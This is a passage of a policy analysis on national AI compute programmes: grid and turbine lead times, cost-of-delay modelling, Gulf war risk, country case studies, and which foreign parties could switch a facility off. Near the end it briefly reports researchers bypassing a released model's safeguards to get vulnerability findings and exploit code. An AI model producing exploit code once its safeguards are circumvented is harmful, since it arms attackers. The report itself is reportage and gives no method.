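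A developer can work on most of these things at once, so the slowest one determines when the site opens. The building takes about two years. Large transformers, which reduce the high voltage of long-distance lines to a level the site can use, often take longer. Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, surveyed American orders in the second quarter of 2025 and found average waits of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power stations to the grid. The IEA's 2026 estimate is two to three years, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, and Dunlop (2026), in *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid*, cites PwC analysts who put the longest waits at four years. The United States imports about 80% of its large transformers, according to 赵 in *美国电网设备短缺加剧，变压器交货周期创历史新高*.

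These waits may get longer before they ease. Trapnell (2026) reports in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* that researchers at Johns Hopkins University expect American supplies of transformers and other grid equipment to fall well behind demand as early as 2027, with acute shortages by 2030. Data centres could account for up to two-thirds of the transformer gap, according to Tuddenham (2026) in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*. Hitachi Energy and Siemens Energy are adding factory capacity in North America, but it won't start producing until about 2028. Utilities in other countries buy from many of the same manufacturers, so they have to compete with American developers who will pay extra for speed.

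New transmission lines can take even longer. In India a typical line between states takes 30 to 36 months, not counting delays from land disputes. One South Korean line is eight years behind schedule, and some British power suppliers have waited ten years or more to feed extra electricity into the grid. Projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts are stuck in connection queues worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. That figure includes power stations and batteries as well as data centres, and many of the requests are speculative.

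Experienced developers deal with the waits by ordering early. Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with their electricity (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer*). A government that approves a budget, then chooses a site, then orders equipment adds the waits together. It would do better to reserve transformers as soon as it knows roughly how much power it wants.

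### What a year's delay costs

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, June 2026) estimates the financial cost of waiting. It models a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre over twelve years in each of ten countries. One hundred megawatts is about the size of the smallest programme that could follow the frontier. In the United States, the data centre would be worth about $10 billion over its life, after costs.

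| Change to the American data centre | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Electricity twice as expensive | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Electricity 50% more expensive | $221 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |
| On-site turbines twice as expensive | $168 million |

Phillips-Robins and his co-authors conclude that time to power, the time from a data centre's approval until its chips are running, matters more than any other factor a government can influence. For each country, they estimate roughly the median time to power for a large developer.

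| Country | Time to power | Main influence |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 months | Officials can order state-owned utilities to give AI priority |
| United States | 24 months | Developers choose permissive states and generate power on site |
| United Kingdom | 34 months | Grid connections take about three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere |
| South Korea | 40 months | Grid improvements often run late |
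| Germany | 42 months | The grid is one of Europe's most congested |

The estimates measure the time from when the developer announces the project or begins construction to when the first chips run, so they leave out the earlier search for land and the first permits. The model allows another twelve months to reach full power. The American estimate starts from 20 real projects. Those with on-site power took 13 months on average, and those on the grid took 25. The Carnegie team raised these figures to 18 and 30 because queues have grown. The estimates for other countries are based on much less evidence. The Indian grid estimate, for example, rests mainly on two projects by one company. The order of the countries is more reliable than the exact number of months.

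The financial side of the model needs several more assumptions. The data centre uses Nvidia's GB200 chips, replaces them every four years, rents them out at $10 an hour at first and keeps them busy 70% of the time. Revenue is the same in every country, and the results average two cases, one with on-site power until the grid connection arrives and one without. The model discounts future money at 6% a year above inflation, and this explains almost the whole cost of delay. Receiving $10 billion of value a year late costs

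$10 billion × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.06) = $566 million,

very close to the model's $550 million.

The model's figures also show how much more a developer could pay for power that came a year sooner. Doubling the price costs $441 million, so each 1% increase costs about $4.4 million, and

$550 million ÷ $4.4 million = 125.

The developer could therefore pay up to 125% more than the normal price for power over the whole life of the data centre. If grid power cost $60 per megawatt-hour, it could pay $135. If it switched to the grid after three of the twelve years, the premium before the switch could be about three times as large.

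This result depends heavily on the hourly rent for chips. In 2025, OpenAI paid a little under $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, or about $5 for a chip like the GB200's, whether or not it used the chip. Carnegie assumes $10 an hour at 70% use, which averages $7, so OpenAI's rate would bring in almost 30% less. In the model, a 5% change in revenue changes the data centre's value by 8.5%. If that ratio holds for a larger change, OpenAI's rate would cut the value to about $5 billion and the cost of a year's delay to about $280 million. The developer could then pay only about 60% more for early power, and a doubled electricity price would cost it more than the delay. Speed would still be worth a lot, but Carnegie's claim that it outweighs everything else holds only while computing power is scarce and expensive.

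A state trying to catch up has another reason to hurry that the model leaves out. The power of the world's largest AI site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But power is useless without chips, so a state that expects to wait three years for its servers gains nothing by paying extra to get electricity in two. A state that only wants to run open-weight models needs 25 megawatts at most, so it may find room at an existing site or rent computing power while it waits.

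### Generating power on the site

Developers who can't wait for the grid usually burn natural gas on site, in turbines or piston engines. xAI's Colossus site in Tennessee uses turbines with about 460 megawatts of capacity. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, got its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying. Carnegie estimates that on-site power saves a year in the United States.

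Large gas turbines are now as hard to get as large transformers. In July 2026, GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Its orders and reservations had reached 122 gigawatts by the end of September, and it expects at least 130 by the end of the year (GE Vernova, 2026). Siemens Energy had a backlog of nearly 70 gigawatts in August and quoted waits of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). The IEA estimates a five-year wait for gas turbines.

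GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power are expanding gas turbine production, and the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo has returned to the American market, according to *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026). But Siemens Energy thinks high demand could last through 2035, according to *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* (Penrod, 2026).

Developers who get on-site power within one or two years mostly use smaller turbines and engines, which are easier to find. The IEA calculates that reliable supply requires 30 to 70% more capacity than the site uses, because some units will always be out of service and the load is uneven. A 100-megawatt data centre would then need 130 to 170 megawatts of generators, which is manageable. A state using 5 to 6 gigawatts to compete at the frontier would need 6.5 to 10 gigawatts of generators, equal to 5 to 8% of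 everything GE Vernova has on order.

The IEA therefore doubts that on-site gas is a faster way to power data centres at scale. Of the American projects it tracks by satellite, only about a fifth have started clearing land or building. Carnegie's one-year saving is believable for a single site of moderate size, especially in a country with cheap gas and willing regulators. It is a poor guide for a country that imports its gas, which would avoid the queue for a grid connection but become dependent on a fuel supplier.

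Nuclear power runs day and night, which suits data centres, but new reactors won't be ready soon. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) reports that technology companies have signed conditional agreements to buy power from small modular reactors, a new type that manufacturers hope to build largely in factories. These agreements bind the customer only if certain conditions are met, so they are closer to an expression of interest than to a power supply. A country with existing reactors and spare output is much better placed. France, which gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, has identified four sites near power stations for "almost immediate grid connection".

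Technology companies are already the largest corporate buyers of renewable power. Most of their contracts pay for wind or solar energy delivered to the grid, so the data centre still needs a grid connection and a supply for calm nights. Solar panels and batteries on or beside the site can remove the need for that connection. Google is building 1.9 gigawatts of wind, solar and battery storage alongside data centres in Minnesota. Manufacturers can supply panels quickly, and solar with batteries may compete with gas on cost in sunny places such as Spain and Australia. But it needs a lot of land, and a developer of such projects told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that permits were the main obstacle.

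The cheapest source of extra power may be the existing grid. Operators size a grid for its busiest hours, so part of it is idle for the rest of the year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that the United States and the European Union could connect about 110 gigawatts of data centres if these cut their demand for 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. Data centres could do this by running on batteries or postponing training. Governments can also charge developers for a place in the queue for grid connections. Industry insiders say two-thirds of data centre requests disappear when the developer has to pay. Texas connects new power stations before it has finished strengthening the lines around them, and limits their output when the lines are full. Connecting a project there takes two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the country.

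### Why cheap energy hasn't been enough

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI, so cheap electricity is less of an attraction for AI companies than it was for aluminium smelters, though countries that have it often expect the same effect. In Carnegie's American case, electricity comes to less than 5% of revenue. About 80% of the cost of building a data centre is chips and other computing equipment, which cost much the same everywhere, and one research firm estimates that the value they lose each year is about seven times the electricity bill. Doubling the price of electricity would cost the American data centre $441 million, so free electricity would save it about the same amount, which is less than it would gain by opening a year earlier.

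Finland and Canada have cheap power and cool climates, but both rank below the United States in the model. India would overtake all three if it could build as fast as the UAE.

China is the clearest case of plentiful energy without frontier capacity. It generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024, but its developers can't get enough good chips to match the largest American sites. Most European countries, by contrast, can buy Nvidia's chips without a licence but can't connect them to the grid quickly.

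Builders also want to be near workers, roads, fibre and customers. Kauf reports that 19 of the 21 large AI sites now under construction in America are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people, and these needs may explain why. A remote dam or gas field offers few of them. It can still work for a state that plans to use the computing power itself, because training doesn't have to happen near the users, but the state would have to pay for the connections that a city already has.

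### War in the Gulf

Carnegie ranks the UAE first, with a data centre there worth 3.5% more than an American one, but that calculation leaves out the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. In March, Iran struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. Its military also threatened AI sites by name, including OpenAI's planned Stargate UAE campus. The war disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, through which the UAE imports building materials.

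The Carnegie team tested a short war and a long one. In the short war, the project opens six months late, construction costs, excluding computing equipment, rise 10%, and war insurance costs 0.5% of the investment each year. The UAE falls 1.7% behind the United States. In the long war, the delay is a year, the same construction costs rise 20%, and insurance costs 1% a year. The UAE falls 7.8% behind and drops to sixth place.

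Both versions may underestimate the cost of insurance. After the fighting began, one estimate put the price of war cover in the Gulf at 5% of the insured value, 19 times the earlier price and five to ten times what the model assumes. By the earlier arithmetic a 100-megawatt site costs about $5 billion, so full cover would cost $250 million a year, and two years of it would cost nearly as much as a one-year delay. Prices straight after an attack are probably a poor guide to the next decade, and few owners would insure everything. But many ordinary policies exclude war, so an owner who doesn't buy war cover bears the risk.

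A strike would also do harm that can't be measured in money if a state relied on one campus for its administration or defence. The state would have to rejoin the queue for chips to replace those it lost. Several smaller sites are harder to destroy than one big one, but they make training harder because the chips have to exchange data constantly. A state outside the region that rents capacity in the Gulf could reduce the risk by keeping a second supply elsewhere.

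### Local opposition in the United States

American developers have been fast partly because they can choose among fifty states, and that freedom is shrinking. Polls show data centres are unpopular. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, which had welcomed the industry, have proposed bills to block new ones, and some members of Congress want a national moratorium. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the broadest bans are unlikely to pass but that opposition is growing quickly. In their model, a year's delay would drop the United States from second place to fifth.

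Electricity bills are a large part of the complaint. The average American household paid 18.19 cents per kilowatt-hour in the first eight months of 2026, about 7% more than a year earlier. Yury Dvorkin, who led the Johns Hopkins study, told Trapnell that utilities have to outbid data centre developers for scarce equipment and pass the cost on to customers. The IEA says a data centre can also lower prices where the grid has spare capacity, because it spreads fixed costs over more electricity. The effect on bills therefore depends on where the data centre is built and who pays for new lines.

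Opposition hasn't yet reduced turbine orders. Siemens Energy's executives said in November 2026 that the midterm elections were unlikely to slow purchases by data centres, though the company profits from those sales. If opposition does start to delay American projects, countries with power and permits ready could attract some of them. But a small country may face just as much opposition at home, and a developer who loses a dispute there can't move the project to another state, as it could in America.

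### Water and emissions in poorer countries

*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the water use and emissions of a cluster of 1,024 H100s, about what a state needs to train a national model. It assumes that the site is in a hot climate and is inefficient, using 80% more electricity than its computing equipment alone.

| Country | Water with evaporative cooling (million litres a year) | Carbon dioxide (tonnes a year) |
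|---|---|---|
| UAE | 34.3 | 9,624 |
| Bangladesh | 32.0 | 14,330 |
| India | 22.9 | 13,795 |
| Kenya | 13.7 | 1,964 |

Evaporative cooling removes heat by evaporating water. Immersion cooling, which puts the servers in a bath of liquid, would cut the cluster's water use in the UAE to 0.57 million litres. Emissions depend mostly on how a country generates its electricity, and the same cluster in Sweden would emit 412 tonnes. These figures are national averages, so they are useful for comparing countries but not for planning a particular site.

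Syed and colleagues conclude that no country can maximise AI sovereignty, minimise environmental damage and keep water and power affordable for its citizens all at once. Judging by their figures, the conflict seems mild for a small cluster. The cluster uses 34.3 million litres of water a year, less than 190 UAE residents use at more than 500 litres a day each. It draws about 2.4 megawatts, which one modest wind turbine can produce on a windy day.

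At the same rates, a programme to follow the frontier with 100,000 H100s would use as much water as 18,000 UAE residents and draw about 230 megawatts around the clock. In Bangladesh, more than a fifth of the land floods in an average year, and power rationing is common. Unless the state built new power stations first, the programme would take electricity from homes and factories. Diesel generators would keep the chips running through power cuts, but they can emit two to three times as much carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour as even the dirtiest national grids. Kenya's grid is much cleaner, but about 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity, and a government in the region would find it hard to justify giving a large new supply to a data centre before them.

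## What national programmes have built so far

Governments have announced far more AI capacity than they have switched on. Outside the United States and China, many countries can run open-weight models on public machines, and several have trained a national model. None of their state-backed programmes has matched the frontier, even with a delay of some months. The UAE will soon have a site big enough to attempt this, but it is building the site for OpenAI.

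### What the totals count

The fullest list is CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of 185 projects last updated in August 2026. It includes a project if a government backs it, ties it to national strategic interests and puts substantial public money into domestic computing, models or data. Infrastructure makes up 59% of the projects, models 32% and data 9%. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

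The ten largest spenders account for about 90% of disclosed investment, and the UAE and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. Below the top tier, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. At $50 million per thousand H100-equivalents, $300 million would install 6,000. That is plenty for a national model, but only 6% of the smallest machine that could follow the frontier.

These totals combine roadmaps, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because the governments' own documents often don't separate them. Budget figures can also be misleading. For example, the entry for Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud lists $3.54 billion and "more than 4,000" Nvidia Blackwell chips. Those chips are equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, which should cost around $500 million to install. The $3.54 billion equals the 13 billion dirhams that the emirate set aside for its whole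 digital strategy from 2025 to 2027, so most of it probably pays for other things.

More than three-fifths of the projects name a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies about 49 of the infrastructure projects (45%). Between April and August 2026, the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37%. This may not mean that projects are becoming more independent, because a project without a foreign partner can still depend on a foreign supplier. For example, the entry for South Korea's A.X K1 lists eleven partners, all Korean, but SK Telecom trained the model on Nvidia chips.

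### Seven programmes

| Programme | Announced | Main public or state-backed machine | Power (megawatts, approximate) | Owner or operator | Target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5 gigawatts | Over 4,000 Blackwell chips in Abu Dhabi's government cloud | 8 | Oracle, with G42 | National model |
| Japan | Over ¥10 trillion for chips and AI by 2030 | 6,128 H200s in ABCI 3.0 (2025) | 6 | AIST, a state research institute | National model |
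| South Korea | 260,000 Nvidia chips, about 50,000 for the government | 1,536 H200s used for A.X K1 | 2 | SK Telecom | National model |
| India | ₹10,372 crore ($1.2 billion) | A pool of 38,000 mixed chips (late 2025) | 30 to 50 | Private cloud companies | National model |
| European Union | Up to seven gigafactories | About 24,000 Nvidia chips in JUPITER (2025) | 20 | EuroHPC and Germany's Jülich research centre | National models |
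| United Kingdom | 20 times more public AI compute by 2030 | 5,448 Nvidia chips in Isambard-AI (2025) | 5 | University of Bristol | Running models |
| Canada | C$2 billion | University clusters with hundreds of chips each (2025) | Under 1 each | Universities | Running models; private firms train their own |

### The UAE and its terms with the United States

In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI. The developers expected 200 megawatts in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National (2025). They missed that date by a few months. Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December that the first two buildings, totalling 200 megawatts, were complete.

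A finished building may not have its chips yet. In November, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* put the site's working capacity at zero, but projected 253,000 H100-equivalents for December and about 2 million by January 2028. The December figure is two and a half times what the smallest follower's programme needs. The UAE's embassy in Washington has promised 500 megawatts in 2026, which would require three more buildings of the same size.

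Iran's attacks have changed the plan for the other four gigawatts. Most of the six people familiar with the project who spoke to Reuters expected the campus to become a network of sites across the country (The Straits Times (2026), in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). Officials are considering air defences and underground halls, and might put the most sensitive military data inside mountains. G42 says work is going as planned. At full size the project could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*), so even a country with abundant energy would have to expand its grid.

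The UAE got its chips by accepting unusual conditions, including cutting its AI ties with China and investing in American data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls the investments "matching investments". They should earn a return, but they tie up money that could have paid for capacity at home. When the two countries unveiled the campus, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate its data centres, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1*.

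The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* reports that G42 is also testing a system that tracks every token the chips process and lets its American partners see in real time how the chips are used. An American official quoted there calls the system voluntary. But Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 the State Department promised continued access to chips only "with demonstrable security compliance", so G42 would have found it hard to refuse the monitoring.

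Since July 2026 some buyers in the UAE have needed no licence for AI chips, unlike most buyers elsewhere in the Gulf. The exemption covers only organisations listed in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The list includes Emirati government agencies, but state-owned companies and government contractors don't qualify on that status alone. It also includes eight American companies, among them OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft, with no expiry date. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 will be removed on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or the US government approves them again. On Epoch AI's schedule, most of the chips for the first gigawatt would arrive after that date.

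In September The Next Web cited a Bloomberg report that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Such a sale would end Emirati control of the company at the centre of the UAE's sovereign AI programme.

The UAE had already reached the second target by itself, or nearly so. In 2023, its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Training it took about 4 × 10^24 operations, twice as many as A.X K1 required, though the institute used chips rented from Amazon. The new campus provides far more computing power than Falcon needed, but the UAE would have to reserve a share of it for its own researchers to get closer to the frontier.

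### Japan and South Korea

Japan promised over ¥10 trillion in November 2024, but much of that is for chip factories such as Rapidus's. Its main public AI machine, ABCI 3.0, opened in January 2025. The economy ministry has also subsidised private clouds, including SoftBank's, which had over 10,000 Nvidia chips by July 2025. Japanese organisations therefore own and operate most of the country's capacity, which gives the state more legal control than the UAE has over Stargate.

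Japanese newspapers reported in December 2025 that the government would also give about ¥1 trillion over five years to a new company backed by SoftBank and the AI developer Preferred Networks. The company is meant to build a trillion-parameter model. The subsidy is roughly $1.3 billion a year, enough to rent about 70,000 H100-equivalents. That would bring Japan within reach of the smallest follower's programme if SoftBank and its partners paid the other costs, including staff.

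South Korea has the most ambitious stated goal. Its lead strategist wants "full-stack" sovereignty, with no critical part under foreign control, according to Chatham House, a London think tank, which also reports that the country announced a $75 billion investment in June 2025. Four months later, Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the government and four Korean business groups. The government's share would equal about 125,000 H100s, roughly the size of a follower's machine, but it will arrive over several years.

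South Korea's government chose five teams in August 2025 to compete to build a national model, and by early 2026 one of them, SK Telecom, had published A.X K1 for anyone to download. The judges enforced the requirement to build from scratch, eliminating Naver, the country's largest internet company, because its entry used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. But all the teams could use Nvidia's chips. South Korea has so far achieved independence in models, which are also available free from elsewhere, but has hardly begun to achieve it in chips, which have no free alternative.

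### India

India started with a target of 10,000 chips in March 2024 and had access to about 38,000 by late 2025. The government invited private cloud companies to offer chips they owned or could get, rather than building a national data centre. It then subsidised the rent so that approved users paid an average of about ₹65 (75 cents) an hour, less than half of what OpenAI paid in 2025.

India's method produced results quickly. The start-up Sarvam got access to 4,096 H100s, and in February 2026 it released a 105-billion-parameter model for Indian languages. But India's 38,000 chips are of several kinds and belong to more than a dozen companies, so nobody can use them all for one training run. India has enough chips for many national models and a large public service. A follower's programme would need several times as many good chips in one place.

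### The European Union

In 2025 the European Commission planned up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. It expected to invite bids by the end of that year and construction to start as early as 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects*. The call opened on 30 July 2026. Bids were due on 12 November, but a week earlier the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, extended the deadline. Its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists two dates, 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027. Before the extension, the Commission hoped to choose winners by early 2027 and start building that year. Construction would take two more years, so the first site is unlikely to open before 2029.

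The EU's AI gigafactories plan now allows up to seven sites, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from investors (Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call to spur over EUR 30 billion* (2026)). Thirty billion euros is about $35 billion, enough for 700,000 H100-equivalents at current prices. That would give each of the seven sites 100,000, the smallest number that could follow the frontier. All seven together would have less than half the computing power Colossus 2 has today.

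The winning companies will own and run the sites, and public bodies will buy time on them. This reduces the risk of an empty data centre, because investors have to find paying customers for the remaining capacity, but it also means that commercial demand will determine how most of the capacity is used. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure access to chips, according to CDE Almería, an EU documentation centre in Spain. These letters may help in dealings with the US government, but they don't reserve supplies of memory or chip-packaging capacity.

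EuroHPC oversees 19 smaller "AI factories", most of them built around supercomputers. The most powerful is JUPITER in Germany, but it also has to serve climate scientists and physicists. Europe's strongest AI developer, the French company Mistral, trained its Large 3 model of December 2025 on 3,000 H200s. European developers are held back by a lack of money for a research programme on top of the final training run. JUPITER's size does not seem to be the constraint, because Europe has been able to support 3,000 such chips for years.

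### The United Kingdom and Canada

Britain's Isambard-AI cost £225 million and opened fully in July 2025. The government plans to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. Twenty times Isambard-AI is about 109,000 H100-equivalents. If one team had all of that capacity in 2030, it would have enough computing to follow the leading AI developers, but the capacity is meant to be shared among researchers.

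In June 2026 the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a sovereign compute strategy to support British AI start-ups (Computer Weekly, *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment*, 2026). The accompanying £1.1 billion is for the chip industry, so it adds little computing power by itself. Britain had earlier divided its computing needs into publicly controlled capacity, private capacity on British soil and capacity abroad. Chatham House thinks this approach is realistic because a fully British system would be unaffordable and impractical.

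Canada's December 2024 strategy divides C$2 billion among public supercomputers, private data centres and help for firms that need to rent chips. If Canada spent all of it on equipment, it could install about 29,000 H100-equivalents. The first large award, up to C$240 million, went to Cohere, a Toronto company that trains its own models, to buy capacity in a new Canadian data centre. The American cloud company CoreWeave was to operate the centre. Canadian developers have since announced sites of 1.2 and 2.4 gigawatts, but announcements of that size are weak evidence of future capacity until someone has ordered the electrical transformers.

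### Where programmes lose time and money

Public tenders are slow, and the frontier advances while they run. South Korea twice invited bids for a national computing centre in 2025 and got none, because the state wanted a 51% stake and the right to make the private partners buy it out later. It dropped those terms and Samsung's IT arm bid, but the opening moved from 2027 to 2028. Britain cancelled a supercomputer in Edinburgh in August 2024 and revived it ten months later. The largest AI site's computing power doubles every seven months, so a fixed-size project that starts a year late will be about 3.3 times smaller relative to the leader. The EU's first delay had about that effect. A delayed project can recover some of the loss by buying newer chips, but only if it hasn't already spent its budget on older ones.

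National programmes also need users for their chips. Chinese media reported in early 2025 that up to 80% of the country's newly built AI computing capacity was idle, after local governments and companies had put up hundreds of data centres, many of them in the wrong place or with the wrong chips. India avoided this by paying for chips that private companies could otherwise rent to someone else, and the UAE avoided it by finding a tenant first. But because India's subsidy lets start-ups rent chips at less than half the market price, they may use them for work that isn't worth the full cost.

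Governments tend to spread capacity around, since every region that pays wants a site. That does little harm if the chips run models for users, because each copy of a model works independently. It does much more harm in training. Seven gigafactories could support seven teams that each struggle to keep up, while putting all their chips on one site could give a single programme almost as much computing power as OpenAI had on average in 2025. A government should therefore decide what its chips are for before it decides how many sites to split them between.

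National models become outdated quickly. CNAS found that 25 projects disclose which open-weight model they adapted, and 14 of them use Meta's Llama. Llama 4 came out in April 2025, and several Chinese open-weight models have since overtaken it. A ministry that spent a year adapting Llama 4 would have released a model worse than a newer one its citizens could download for free. A model trained from scratch would also be outdated on release if the work took long enough.

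The local texts, recordings and tests that go into such a model stay useful much longer, because developers can reuse them with each new base model. Yet data projects make up only 9% of the index. Countries would probably get more from their model budgets if they treated the data as the main product and expected to replace the model every year.

### Is partial sovereignty worth buying?

Critics argue that most of these programmes give only the appearance of control. According to CNAS, a national data centre built to escape dependence on American cloud companies just creates another dependence, usually on Nvidia's chips. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Tony Blair Institute, criticises "sovereignty as a service", in which technology firms sell local clouds that look independent but leave the customer more tied to them. It argues that most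 states should secure access to the best foreign models and concentrate on using them widely. The institute's largest donor is Larry Ellison of Oracle, which sells such clouds, so its preference for foreign suppliers deserves some caution. But it makes a strong argument that a government that requires its hospitals and offices to use a weak national model gives them a worse tool every day, to guard against a loss of foreign access that may never happen.

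Song and colleagues still want enough domestic capacity to keep defence, health care and basic administration going if foreign access fails. Defenders of the programmes claim other benefits, some better supported than others.

National programmes have shown their clearest benefits in language. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI and Singapore's SEA-LION serve languages that American developers have little commercial reason to prioritise, and Switzerland's Apertus lets outsiders inspect how it was trained. The language advantage may shrink as general models improve at smaller languages, though foreign companies are unlikely to match Apertus's openness. Gains in skills are harder to measure. SK Telecom's engineers learned how to train a model with over 500 billion parameters, which they couldn't have learned by buying a service, but a country keeps such skills only if it gives its engineers another model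 to train.

The boldest claim is that owning computing power gives a state bargaining power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, argues that foreign governments will "think twice" about cutting off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. It puts Europe's share at about 5%, or 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The argument applies only to machines that Europeans could use as they chose in a dispute, and American companies own or rent much of Europe's capacity. A 5% share is also unlikely to deter anyone. Europe's control over ASML's machines probably gives it more bargaining power than its data centres do.

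The UAE successfully bargained for computing power with money, energy and military cooperation. It also accepted American monitoring and an expiry date, which gave Washington new leverage in future negotiations.

The case for partial control is strongest where the aim is modest. Take a country with 10 million regular users of AI and an annual output of $500 billion. The 25,000 H100-equivalents that could serve them cost $1.3 billion, or about $325 million a year over four years. Suppose that AI does 5% of the country's work and that foreign services stop for a month. The loss could reach

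$500 billion × 5% ÷ 12 = $2.1 billion.

Ignoring running costs, a machine kept purely as a spare would pay for itself if the chance of such a month was above about 16% a year. If AI did 20% of the work, a chance of 4% would be enough. These figures use upper limits on the loss, because people would find other ways to do some of the work, and a spare machine with an open-weight model wouldn't replace everything the foreign services did. But if the machine served the public every day, it would replace services the state would have had to buy anyway, and the extra cost of independence could be close to nothing.

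A follower's programme is much harder to justify this way. It costs several times as much, and what it adds matters mostly if foreign developers stop publishing their models. A government has little reason to pay for one unless it expects that to happen, in which case it has to start several years beforehand, because once publication stops it would be too late to join the queues for chips and power.

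## Checking who can switch the facility off

A state can pay for a data centre and build it on its own soil, yet still lose the use of it within hours if a foreign government gives an order to the company that runs it. The chips are much harder to stop from abroad, because a chip with electricity and working software can run day to day without its maker.

For each part of a finished facility, the table shows what would still work if someone withdrew only that part. The times are estimates, and the figure for spare parts assumes that 5 to 10% of chips fail in a year.

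| Part | Who could stop it, and how | How fast | After a day | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and grid connection | The host government, by closing the site or cutting its power | Hours | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless the owner can move the chips |
| Owner | Its home government, through sanctions or a forced sale; lenders, through the courts | Weeks to months | Everything | Nearly everything | Depends on the new owner |
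| Operator | Its home government, by an order; the company itself, by withdrawing staff and logins | Hours | Little or nothing | Basic services, if a local team takes over | Nearly everything |
| Chips and firmware | The chip's maker, by refusing updates, or remotely if the chip has an off switch | Months without a switch, seconds with one | Everything, without a switch | Everything | Nearly everything, with unrepaired security flaws |
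| Spare parts | The seller or its government, by refusing shipments | Weeks | Everything | Nearly everything | 90 to 95% of the chips |
| Cloud software | The software company, by ending the licence | Hours if the software has to contact its maker, months if it doesn't | Nothing, or everything | Basic services on replacement software | Nearly everything |
| Closed model | The developer or its government, by ending access | Hours | Nothing | A substitute model | A substitute model |
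| Downloaded model | Nobody abroad | Never | Everything | Everything | Everything, but the model is old |
| Staff | Their employer or home government, by recalling them | Days | Everything | Most services, if local engineers know the system | Everything, if the state has trained replacements |

The host government is a threat only to a state that rents capacity abroad. For a facility at home, the dangerous dependencies are those that can be cut off within hours: the operator, the cloud software and a closed model, which a developer runs on its own servers without releasing the weights (the model's parameters). The facility needs these continuously, as it needs electricity.

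### The order that withdrew two models

The figure of "hours" for a closed model comes from a real case. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defence against cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

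In a letter that Anthropic received on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using two of its models, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

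Commerce had used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence, effective immediately. The department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

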